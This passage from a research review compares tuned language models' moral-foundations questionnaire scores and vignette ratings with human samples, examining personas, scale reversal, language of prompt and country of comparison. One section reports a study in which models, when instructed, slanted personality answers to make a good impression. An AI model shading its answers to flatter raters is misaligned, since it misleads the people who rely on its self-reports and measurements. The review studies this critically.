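| Qwen3-14B | 8.98 | 4.42 | 6.26 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | Failed check | None | 1.81 |

For the two models that passed in both directions, reversing the scale cut the distance roughly in half. Andersen and Dichas say they cannot tell which direction is closer to a model's real profile, so they report the average without claiming it is more accurate. Averaging removes the effect of a simple preference for high or low digits but may not remove more complicated biases.

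In any sample, people's squared distances from the sample average have a mean equal to the number of scores, which is five here. Gemma 4, at 3.65, is therefore closer to the center of the Norwegian sample than the typical Norwegian is, and Qwen3-14B is only slightly further out. But a model that scored 21 on every foundation, regardless of the questions, would have a squared distance of about 3.8, going by the published averages, standard deviations and correlations. That is close to Gemma 4's distance and much smaller than Qwen3-14B's. A small distance is therefore poor evidence of human-like morality unless other evidence shows that the model's answers depend on what the items say.

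The separate scores are more informative. On the averaged profile, Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, about six points above the Norwegians on each, while its binding scores stayed near the human averages. The gap between its care and fairness scores and its binding scores was about 11 points, roughly twice the Norwegians' gap. We would expect this pattern if training had raised care and fairness and left the other scores unchanged, but without Gemma 4's base model we can't know whether it did.

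Qwen3-14B does not fit that pattern. It also scored higher than the Norwegians on care and fairness, by a smaller margin, but its purity score was 26.7 against their 20.0, about as high as their care score. Qwen3-8B had a similarly high purity score and was the only one of the three below the human average on care, but its results come from the normal scale alone. If safety training lowers every assistant's purity score, either it had little effect on these two or their scores were even higher before it.

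### The effect of a persona

Andersen and Dichas next added a short description to the prompt, asking the model to answer as an adult Norwegian on a web panel. The description mentions a Nordic welfare society and a moderate moral outlook typical of Norwegians, but does not name the foundations or give any scores. Adding it reduced the squared distance by 44% for Gemma 4 and 62% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B's distance fell by 77% on the normal scale, and the model now passed the attention check about 98% of the time when the scale was reversed.

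The researchers take Qwen3-8B's improvement as a sign that, for some models, the questionnaire measures nothing stable until the model is prompted to play a respondent. The persona's wording may be a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. The description ends by saying that this person answers honestly and attentively, which may by itself have made the model more attentive. The word "moderate" could also have drawn extreme scores toward the middle of the scale, where many of the human averages lie. Testing these phrases separately would show how much of the improvement comes from the Norwegian details.

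Two other personas show how far a prompt can move a profile, one of a person devoted to protecting the vulnerable and the other of a person devoted to loyalty, order and tradition. Andersen and Dichas added the rise in the binding average from the first persona to the second to the fall in the individualizing average. Out of a possible 60 points, the total was 32.6 for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. It was below 2 for two of the three models that had failed the attention check, and none of the three passed when given the persona of an ordinary Norwegian.

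A profile measured without a persona is therefore one of many the same model can produce, and it is closer to a default setting than to a person's settled convictions. It is still worth measuring because many users don't give an assistant a persona.

### Do the scores predict behavior?

Jung and colleagues tested more broadly whether questionnaires made for people work on models. They gave 17 models the MFQ-30, a questionnaire on sexism and another on racism. The models ranged from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all but one were tuned.

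The researchers first changed the questions in ways that should not affect the answers. When they reworded the items, the models kept their answers about as often as the 144 Americans who took both versions, except for a few models on the racism questionnaire. Reversing the answer options changed more answers. On the MFQ-30, models kept between 40% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 72% (Llama 3.1 70B) of their answers.

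These percentages exaggerate the problem for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62% of its MFQ-30 answers when the researchers reversed the options, but only 67% when they replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Much of its inconsistency may therefore be ordinary sampling noise. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% after the punctuation change, so the reversal itself probably caused its inconsistency. The measure also counts a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" as a complete failure, although that change would barely affect a foundation's score.

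Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with what the models did in more realistic tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women, and counted the gender-stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users. To test morality, they had the models give advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work or tell a friend that she smells. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored the moral foundation being tested, and its judgments matched those of human judges on 88 of 100 answers.

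Questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with the corresponding behavior for all five moral foundations. If the questionnaires worked as intended, models with higher scores should have shown more of that behavior. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous. The researchers suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safety behavior that an ordinary request for a letter does not.

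This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the MFQ-30 to predict what an assistant will do. But the moral part of the result is weaker than the headline result suggests. The models gave very similar advice. For instance, the share of answers favoring authority only ranged from 23% to 34%, and repeated runs of the same model often differed by several points. With so little variation, it would have been hard to predict which model would score higher, even with a good questionnaire. Only 16 models completed this part, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance.

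The tasks may also be at fault. A model might advise someone to confront a smelly friend because it values honesty, and the study would still count this as support for purity. The questionnaires did agree with one another in the expected ways. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that gave more weight to fairness tended to show less hostile sexism (–0.37). But these patterns may hold only when models answer questionnaires.

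### Do models have the traits at all?

Peereboom and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether any underlying trait causes a model's answers. A questionnaire assumes that one does. If so, answers to items that measure the same trait should rise and fall together, and factor analysis finds such groups of items. But a model will always produce answers that a researcher can average, whether or not a trait causes them.

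In one study, 365 British people and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) answered two personality questionnaires. The people's answers mostly formed the expected groups. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way every time, which made the analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to a questionnaire about dark traits, such as sadism and entitlement, did not have enough in common to analyze. On a general personality questionnaire, their answers formed mostly arbitrary groups. One group was almost entirely reverse-scored items, which suggests that the models reacted more to the direction of the wording than to the content.

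GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for sadistic cruelty was higher than people's, which might look alarming on its own. But its scores for honesty and humility rose along with its scores for all four dark traits, with correlations of about 0.4, while in people those correlations ran from –0.33 to –0.57. A respondent could be both more honest and more sadistic than average, but it is much more likely that the model's scores did not mean what they mean in people.

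How damaging this is depends on whether a model is more like a population or an individual. Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population and its 401 sets of answers as samples from it. If a model is more like one person, their method is much less informative. Someone who filled in the same questionnaire 401 times would also produce mostly random variation, and factor analysis of the answers would not reveal their personality. The researchers accept this limitation but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still have been negatively related.

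Jung and colleagues avoid factor analysis for this reason and treat each model as an individual. The equivalent test for moral foundations would need answers from many different models, to see whether models with high care scores also have high fairness scores. Andersen and Dichas could not examine such relationships within a model either, because they asked each item in a separate conversation. An average profile that matches people's does not show that the foundations correlate with each other as they do in people.

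### Answers that make a good impression

People often adjust their answers to look better, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. A model could do the same if post-training taught it to give answers raters approve of. On the MFQ-30, hardly anyone would think less of a respondent for valuing compassion or justice, but many would for saying that men and women have different roles in society. A model that answered to please a typical rater could therefore score high on care and fairness and lower on some binding items.

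Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, studied how easily models can slant their answers to make a good impression. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The models played 50 invented people whose trait levels the researchers had fixed in advance. They answered as each person twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to make the best possible impression.

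With ordinary rating scales, all nine models shifted all five traits in the flattering direction, about as much as people told to fake their answers. The researchers then paired statements that were almost equally flattering but concerned different traits, and asked which described the persona better. With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The paired answers still recovered most of the personas' intended traits reasonably well, though less accurately than honest ratings did.

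The experiment shows that models can slant their answers when told to. It does not show how much they do this unprompted, and it did not include moral questions. Even so, it suggests a useful test for the MFQ-30. If a model's high care score came mainly from choosing answers that look good, the score should fall when the model must choose between each care statement and an equally flattering statement about loyalty or purity.

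Simply counting answers to paired questions can reveal only relative shifts after training. If a respondent chooses care over purity, care gains a point and purity doesn't, so the total across foundations stays fixed. Okada and colleagues address this with a statistical model that estimates a separate strength for each trait from the pattern of choices. A study of absolute shifts in moral foundations would need something similar.

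Treating desirability as an error here is also debatable. If post-training raises a model's care score by making it give socially approved answers more often, it has really changed the profile. It is unclear whether the change also affects the model's advice and conduct, or only its answers to questions that look like a test.

### What careful elicitation can rescue

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that many of these failures come from poor methods or weak models. Serapio-García and colleagues, in a study that Jung and colleagues review, found a personality test both reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. The nine models that Okada and colleagues tested reproduced assigned personalities well under honest instructions, so their answers must have depended on the items' content. Andersen and Dichas found that the order in which a model ranks the foundations can stay much the same even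 when the scores change.

Their evidence that the rankings are stable comes from comparing them across four closing cues. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.96 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.76 for NorMistral-7B, two of the models that failed the attention check. Stability is thus not enough for a meaningful profile, although it is necessary. A model whose answers don't depend on the content can still rank the foundations consistently, because any small, steady bias will put one score slightly above another.

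Gemma 4 provides better support because it passed the check in both directions. Its care and fairness scores were each about three points lower with the scale reversed, but the gap between its individualizing and binding foundations was about 11 points both on the normal scale and when averaged over the two directions. Subtracting one set of scores from the other mostly cancels out a preference for high digits, just as it does a person's tendency to agree with everything. For tuned models that pass control items, the gap and the broad order of the foundations are therefore more trustworthy than the individual scores or how far they are from people's.

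The same defense does not work for a base model that only partly responds to the items. Its even spread of probability pulls every foundation's score toward 21 and shrinks the gap toward zero. Subtracting one average from another cannot undo that. Before comparing the base model with its tuned version, a researcher would have to show that both pass the control items under the same prompt.

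## Questionnaire scores of tuned models compared with people

The clearest evidence that tuned models give relatively more weight to care and fairness than people do comes from a set of fifteen MFQ-30 profiles. Other questionnaire studies are less consistent. In one, the models score higher than people on all five foundations. In others, the result depends on the language of the prompt or on which country's human scores are used for comparison.

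### Fifteen default profiles

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ-30 to fifteen models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Llama families. Each model answered the whole questionnaire ten times, one item per prompt, at a temperature of 0.1. The study is mainly about role-play, but it also reports each model's scores without a persona.

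Costa and colleagues had no human respondents, but their scores are averages from 0 to 5, so the Norwegian and moderate American averages can be converted to the same scale. The table shows both, along with the average of all fifteen models and six individual profiles.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian sample | 3.45 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.94 |
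| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | 0.89 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 3.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.50 | 3.83 | 1.83 | 2.17 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 0.47 |
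| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.33 |

The models' average gap is about twice as wide as in either human sample, and roughly four-fifths of the difference comes from higher care and fairness scores. Loyalty and authority scores are only slightly below the human averages. Purity scores are 0.38 lower than those of Norwegians, but only 0.15 lower than those of moderate Americans.

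Fourteen of the fifteen models score above the Norwegians on both care and fairness, and thirteen have a wider gap. The models' scores are much less consistent on the binding foundations, with eleven below the Norwegians on purity but only eight on loyalty.

Models with similar gaps can have quite different profiles. Llama 4 Maverick scores higher than the Norwegians on care and fairness and almost the same on loyalty and authority. Claude Haiku 4.5 has nearly the same gap, but mostly because its binding scores are low. DeepSeek V3 also has a similar gap, although it scores above the Norwegians on all five foundations.

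The two models with the narrowest gaps go against the hypothesis. GPT-4.1 Nano scores between 3.1 and 4.0 on every foundation, so its purity score is more than a point above the human averages. It may give purity that much weight, or it may rate items fairly highly regardless of their content. An attention check would help distinguish these explanations, but Costa and colleagues used only the 30 scored items.

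Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well below people on care and slightly above them on purity, but there are reasons to doubt these scores. It scored exactly 2.00 on care, loyalty and authority, with a standard error of zero, while its standard error on fairness was a full point. This is strange because it gave the steadiest answers of any model in the rest of the study. It may have given usable ratings for only a few items.

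### How far personas move the scores

The researchers then had each model answer as 100 different personas, each defined by a short description such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". For each of the 30 items, they calculated the model's average rating under each persona, then the standard deviation of those 100 averages. The mean of the 30 standard deviations, which they used to measure a model's sensitivity to personas, ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

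A single persona can change models' scores by more than the difference between models and people. When the models played a traditionalist who believes that Christmas should be celebrated only in December, their average purity score rose from 1.95 to 4.40 and their authority score from 2.55 to 4.58. The binding foundations then scored higher than care and fairness. Playing a skeptical statistician lowered the models' purity score to 1.02 and their care score to 2.91.

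Purity ratings varied more across personas than care ratings did, with an average standard deviation of 0.98 compared with 0.63 for care. This may be partly because default care scores are already near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

### Models that agree with everything

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* that the models they tested scored above people on every foundation. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model which they chose because it lacks extensive guardrails. The researchers used agreement statements from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns", but no relevance ratings. They do not say how many times each model answered.

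The four models' answers were pooled and compared with those of the 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives in the 2009 study. The table shows how far the models' default scores were above each group's.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above liberals by | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.70 |
| Above conservatives by | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

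Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models do not lean consistently toward either liberals or conservatives. They suggest that models may tend to agree with statements, or that the study's prompt may have encouraged agreement. Comparing each group's gap between individualizing and binding scores removes most of the effect of that tendency. The models' gap is about 1.1 points narrower than the liberals' and about 0.25 points wider than the conservatives', so on this measure the models are between the two groups but much closer to the conservatives.

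The paper describes a scale from 1 to 6, but the prompt uses one from 0 to 5. If the researchers did not convert the answers, every difference in the table is off by one point, but the comparisons between gaps are unaffected.

The role-play results are also evidence against a strongly liberal default, because the models' default answers were close to the ones they gave when told to answer as a conservative. The only statistically significant change under that instruction was a 0.34-point drop in fairness. When the researchers told the models to answer as a liberal, purity fell by 1.67 points and authority by 1.59.

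That portrayal was not very accurate, especially when the researchers added demographic details. They used survey data on American liberals and conservatives to write fourteen personas for each side, including a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa. With the conservative personas, the models scored almost 1.4 points above actual conservatives on both authority and purity.

These results conflict less with the fifteen profiles than they appear to. GPT-4o Mini is in both studies, and in Costa and colleagues' results it also scores above the Norwegians on all five foundations. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues tested two small commercial models and a deliberately uncensored one, so their average may be a poor guide to larger assistants such as GPT-4.1.

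### Fairness as equal incomes

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the MFQ-2, which scores equality and proportionality separately. Four models each answered the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Aksoy also drew 100 people at random from the survey by Atari and colleagues for every language except Chinese and Farsi, which had too few responses.

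The table averages each model's scores over the six languages that have human samples. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | People's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.52 | 4.57 | 3.93 | 3.61 | Near Llama |
| Equality | 2.63 | 2.78 | 2.38 | 2.51 | Above all four |
| Proportionality | 3.84 | 4.04 | 3.42 | 3.14 | Near GPT-3.5 |
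| Loyalty | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.98 | Near both GPT models |
| Authority | 3.42 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.10 | Near GPT-4o mini |
| Purity | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.84 | 2.69 | Between the GPT models and the other two |

The last column is inferred, because Aksoy plots the human averages without printing them but does report which models differ significantly from people. Llama's care score does not differ significantly from the human average, so people must average near 3.9. The GPT models differ and score much higher than Llama, so they are almost certainly above people, and Mistral is below. The same reasoning works for proportionality, loyalty and authority. On equality and purity, all four models differ from people, so the table shows the human position that best fits the sizes of the test statistics.

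The two GPT models fit the hypothesis on care but not on purity, where they seem to score slightly higher than people. Llama and Mistral score lower than people on all three binding foundations and both kinds of fairness, and no higher on care. Their profiles therefore look more like a general tendency to give low agreement ratings than a preference for care and fairness.

Low equality scores are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they might seem, because all six equality items are about dividing money, resources or rewards equally, as in "I believe that everyone should be given the same quantity of resources in life". Harmlessness training penalizes discrimination, but it would not obviously lead a model to support equal incomes.

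Aksoy's prompt may also have affected the scores. It told the models not to apologize, use words such as "cannot" or "unfortunately", or write negative sentences about the subject. These rules were meant to prevent refusals and commentary, but they could also make a model less likely to reject a statement.

### The language of the prompt

Averaging scores across languages hides large differences between them. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.43 on authority in Spanish and 4.49 in Russian, and Mistral NeMo scored 2.44 on care in Arabic and 4.43 in French. Such a model can score well below people on a foundation in one language and above them in another.

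The language of the questionnaire can change which group of foundations scores higher. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap between the two groups is about 0.3 in English and –0.2 in Russian with equality as the measure of fairness, but 1.0 and 0.6 with proportionality.

Aksoy takes the variation as a sign that models adapt to different cultures rather than imposing English norms everywhere. This may be partly true, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scores at least a point higher in Russian than in Spanish on all six foundations. A cultural difference would more likely raise some foundations and lower others. Higher scores on all six may just mean that the model is more inclined to agree in one language, perhaps because of the translation's wording or because it follows instructions less well in the other.

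Aksoy also grouped the languages into Western (English, French, Russian and Spanish) and non-Western. Aksoy reports that purity scores are consistently higher in the Western group, but GPT-4o mini's scores for each language in the same paper average 3.21 in the Western group and 3.47 in the non-Western group. The paper's summary seems to have swapped these two figures. The other three models do score higher on purity in the Western languages, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the Irish and Egyptian averages.

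### The choice of country

GPT-4o mini scored 3.35 on purity in Aksoy's English test, well above the Irish average of 2.51 and well below the Egyptian average of 4.19. Whether the model scores higher or lower than people therefore depends on which human sample it is compared with.

Asking in the local language reduces the difference but does not remove it. In Arabic, GPT-4o mini's purity score was 3.75, closer to the Egyptians' but still lower. Its care score fell from 4.90 in English, which was above the Egyptians' 4.38, to 3.92 in Arabic, which was below it.

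In Arabic, the model scores lower than Egyptians on nearly every foundation, but the relative weight of the two groups of foundations is almost the same. Its scores are lower on care, equality and proportionality, and its three binding scores average 3.72, compared with 4.26 for Egyptians. If proportionality is used as the measure of fairness, the gap between the individualizing and binding averages is 0.09 for the model and 0.11 for Egyptians.

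National differences on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) appear to be real. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the MFQ-2 averages of fifteen countries with foundation scores it derived from the World Values Survey. Countries ranked similarly in both sources on these three foundations, with correlations of at least 0.84. The sources agreed weakly or not at all on the other foundations, perhaps because the World Values Survey questions were a poor match. This makes it harder to confirm with a second survey that a model exceeds a country's average on care.

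A national average also depends on who took part. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), a summary of the research behind the MFQ-2, reports that women put more weight than men on equality and purity, and that religious people scored higher on all three binding foundations. The respondents were educated enough to complete the survey online. Even within one country, a sample with more religious people or fewer graduates could change how the same model compares with people.

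Researchers can avoid choosing a single country by asking the model to answer as a member of each. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with two Llama, two Mistral and two Qwen models, ranging from 7 to 123 billion parameters. Each model took the MFQ-2 as a respondent from each of the 19 countries in the survey by Atari and colleagues, 50 times per country. The prompt named the country and gave little other information about the respondent.

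Qwen2.5 7B came closest to the human answers, with an average difference of 0.82, and Mistral 7B was furthest away, at 3.49. Larger models did not always match people more closely, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a difference of 1.14. The unit is unclear because some reported differences exceed 4, which is impossible for an average on a scale from 1 to 5, so it is safer to use the figures to rank the models than to measure how far each is from people.

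Münker concludes that the models flatten moral differences between countries and represent Western views better than others. The first conclusion holds for some of the models. Changing the country did not significantly affect Mistral 7B's answers on 34 of the 36 items, but it did affect Qwen2.5 7B's answers on all but two. The results give little support to the second. The average difference between the models' scores and people's was 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones. Japan was the outlier, at 2.97.

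Münker's study shows that naming a country is an unreliable way to obtain that country's profile from a model. Münker does not report scores for the separate foundations, so the study cannot show whether the models overstate care or understate purity.

### The results side by side

The table compares the models with people in each study. It includes two of the Norwegian-language profiles that Andersen and Dichas published in September 2026.

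| Models | People | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, average of 15 | Norwegians | Both above | All slightly below | Wider gap, mostly from an absolute rise in care and fairness |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, same study | Norwegians | Both above | All above | Narrower gap, with all five higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same study | Norwegians | Both below | Loyalty and authority below, purity slightly above | Narrower gap |
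| Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, four pooled | American liberals | Both slightly above | All well above | Narrower gap, with all five higher |
| The same four | American conservatives | Both above | All above | Slightly wider gap, with all five higher |
| Aksoy, two GPT models | Speakers of six languages | Care above, equality below, proportionality equal or above | Loyalty equal, authority equal or below, purity above | Absolute rise in care; gap unknown |
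| Llama and Mistral, same study | Speakers of six languages | Care equal or below, both kinds of fairness below | All below | Absolute fall in most scores; gap unknown |
| Münker, six models as 19 nationalities | 19 national samples | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| Andersen and Dichas, Gemma 4 | Norwegians | Both above | All near the human averages | Wider gap, from an absolute rise in care and fairness |
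| Qwen3-14B, same study | Norwegians | Both above | Purity well above | Absolute rise in care, fairness and purity |

High care scores are the most common result. An absolute fall in the binding scores is much less consistent, and purity is above the human average in several rows. The questionnaire results therefore only partly support the usual description of tuned models as giving more weight to harm and less to everything else.

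Most of these models have since been replaced, and questionnaire scores for the newer ones are scarce. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) covers ten more recent or larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it uses forced choices between acts instead of a questionnaire. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Purity had the lowest rating in all ten models, authority had the highest in eight, and care was below authority in every one.

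The low purity ratings look similar to earlier findings, but the high authority ratings do not. Neither result can be compared directly with MFQ scores, because a foundation's rating depends on which acts represent it. Elo ratings, like other forced-choice scores, are also only relative.

### The missing base models

None of these questionnaire studies compares a tuned model with its own base model, so they can't show whether tuning raised or lowered a score. For example, the fifteen assistants averaged 4.11 on care, which is above the Norwegian average, but tuning would have lowered their score if their base models averaged 4.5.

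Costa and colleagues try to separate the effects of the training stages by comparing model families. They measured how much a model's ratings varied when it answered the same item repeatedly as the same persona. Claude models were about 30 times steadier than the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models, and model family explained 96% of the variation in steadiness. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to post-training. Sensitivity to personas differed much less between models, so they attribute it to pre-training, the text-prediction stage that produces a base model.

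This is a reasonable guess, but models in the same family may share training text and design as well as post-training methods. How consistently a model answers is also separate from its moral profile, since it can give the same answer every time whether it scores high or low on purity.

Comparing models within a family is not much more conclusive. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano belong to the same series, yet their gaps are 3.07 and 0.47. If OpenAI trained both to similar standards of harmlessness, those standards alone cannot determine the profile. But the smaller model may have understood the items less well or started from a base model with a different profile.

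Wizard-Vicuna lacks guardrails, but comparing it with the commercial assistants would not isolate the effect of safety training. It has a different base model, so even a large difference in scores could have existed before tuning. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also pooled its scores with the others in their main analysis.

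## Judgments of loyalty, purity and other violations in short scenarios

On the moral foundations vignettes, which ask for judgments of particular acts, the most consistent difference between tuned models and people is that the models judge disloyal acts more leniently. The evidence on purity is mixed, and many models judge purity violations quite severely.

### How Kirgis compared models with people

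In the broadest comparison, a November 2025 paper, Kirgis gave the 116 moral vignettes to 21 tuned models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones. Each prompt contained one vignette and the original 0-to-4 answer scale.

For most models, Kirgis asked about each vignette ten times and averaged the answers. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he could see the probabilities of the likeliest answers, so he used those instead. His formula resembles the one that Andersen and Dichas used, but it covers only the three likeliest ratings and does not rescale their probabilities:

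score = Σ sₖ × pₖ, for k from 1 to 3

Here sₖ is a rating and pₖ is its probability. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.60 to "2", 0.25 to "1" and 0.10 to "3", its score is 1.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.75. The formula leaves out the remaining 5%, which has the same effect as counting it as a rating of 0. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to one would give 1.84. As printed, the formula could make these models look slightly too lenient on every foundation.

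Kirgis then compared each provider's ratings with the averages that the vignettes' developers had collected from people:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (m − h)

Here m is the provider's rating of a vignette, h is the average human rating of the same vignette, and n is the number of vignettes for the foundation. The table shows the calculation for three invented loyalty vignettes.

| | Models (m) | People (h) | Difference |
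|---|---|---|---|
| First vignette | 1.5 | 2.0 | –0.5 |
| Second vignette | 1.7 | 1.8 | –0.1 |
| Third vignette | 1.9 | 2.5 | –0.6 |
| Average | 1.7 | 2.1 | –0.4 |

The result of –0.4 means that the models rate these acts as less wrong than people do, by four-tenths of a point on average.

The human raters were all aged 18 to 40. Older Americans tend to be more conservative, so the models could differ more from American adults as a whole than from these raters.

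### What the 21 models condemned

The models ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as people. On average, they rated care, fairness and liberty violations as more severe than people did, and loyalty, authority and purity violations as less severe. The gap between their ratings of the individualizing and binding foundations was therefore wider than people's. Models and people differed most on loyalty.

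OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings to loyalty violations. Only xAI's and Meta's models judged breaches of convention at least as harshly as people did. These breaches served as control scenarios, one of which describes someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one. The other providers' models rated such acts close to zero, so they were not condemning everything.

Kirgis used principal component analysis to see which models resembled each other. This method reduces many ratings to a few dimensions that capture most of the variation. The first dimension mostly reflected loyalty. The second separated models stricter about purity from those stricter about fairness and liberty. OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo formed a separate cluster, while the Meta, DeepSeek and xAI models were closer to the human average.

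For almost every provider, larger and more capable models differed more from people. They put less weight on loyalty and authority, and more on care, fairness and liberty. Size may not be the cause, since a provider's more capable models are usually also its newer ones, with different training data and post-training. The analysis may cover less data than the rest of the paper, since the appendix describes 16 sets of responses to 100 questions and the main text describes 21 models and 116 vignettes.

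The relationships among the foundations only partly matched the theory's predictions. As expected, models strict about one binding foundation tended to be strict about the other two. But strictness about care was not strongly related to strictness about fairness, and was more closely related to strictness about purity and authority. Kirgis suggests that this is because all providers try to prevent toxic outputs. A simpler possibility is that some models give higher ratings to most kinds of violation.

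Kirgis says that the similarities among models from the same provider are consistent with an effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, but that his design cannot establish that training caused them.

### A second set of ratings

Another vignette study supports the wider gap but not all of the absolute differences. In the 2026 conference paper *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 of the vignettes to GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and a Mistral model. They typed the prompts into the public chat pages, where the provider's hidden instructions can influence the answers. Each model rated the full set five times, in a different order each time.

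*MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the human averages for the original vignettes: 2.79 for care, 2.80 for fairness, 1.99 for loyalty, 2.34 for authority, 2.81 for purity and 2.57 for liberty. With liberty excluded, people's average for the individualizing foundations is about 0.42 higher than their average for the binding ones. All six models have a wider gap.

| | Gap between individualizing and binding ratings |
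|---|---|
| People | 0.42 |
| Grok 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| Mistral | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 | 0.93 |

Loyalty again stands out, with the six models averaging 1.50, about half a point below people. On fairness, they averaged 2.86, almost the same as people. The comparison is approximate because the human averages cover the full set of moral vignettes, while the models rated a selection.

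The gap between individualizing and binding averages is wider in GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 than in people, but for different reasons. GPT-4's is wider mostly because it is more lenient about binding violations. It averaged 2.52 on care and 2.98 on fairness, so its individualizing average of 2.75 is close to people's 2.80, but its binding average must be about 2.0, compared with people's 2.4. DeepSeek V3's is wider mostly because it is stricter about care and fairness. It averaged 3.13 on care and 3.15 on fairness, well above people's averages, while its binding average of about 2.3 is close to theirs.

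Gemini 2.0 Flash also rated care violations less severely than people do, at 2.31, so Kirgis's finding that models judge care violations more harshly does not hold for every model. This study also does not support his expectation that Anthropic's models might respond more strongly to loyalty than OpenAI's, since Claude 3 averaged 1.19 on loyalty and GPT-4 averaged 1.30.

Loyalty is one of the less stable foundations in Oliver and colleagues' data, although they emphasize that the ratings are stable. They measured how well a model's five ratings of each vignette agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Across the six models, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 for purity and from 0.05 (Gemini) to 0.57 for loyalty. Gemini's rating of any single loyalty vignette is therefore uninformative, though its average for loyalty may still be informative.

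### Choosing the worse of two acts

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of vignettes to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked which act was worse. They divided care into physical and emotional harm, which made seven kinds of violation, and sorted the vignettes into six sets by how severely people had rated them.

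In choices averaged over all six sets, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Purity violations came second or third. Emotional harm came only fifth or sixth, so a high rating for care can depend on which kind of harm the scenarios describe.

In an earlier experiment that used the same kind of choice, most people also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, so these rankings do not show that models undervalue loyalty compared with people. The vignettes also make this ranking more likely, because people had rated the physical-harm scenarios more severely than the loyalty scenarios in every set.

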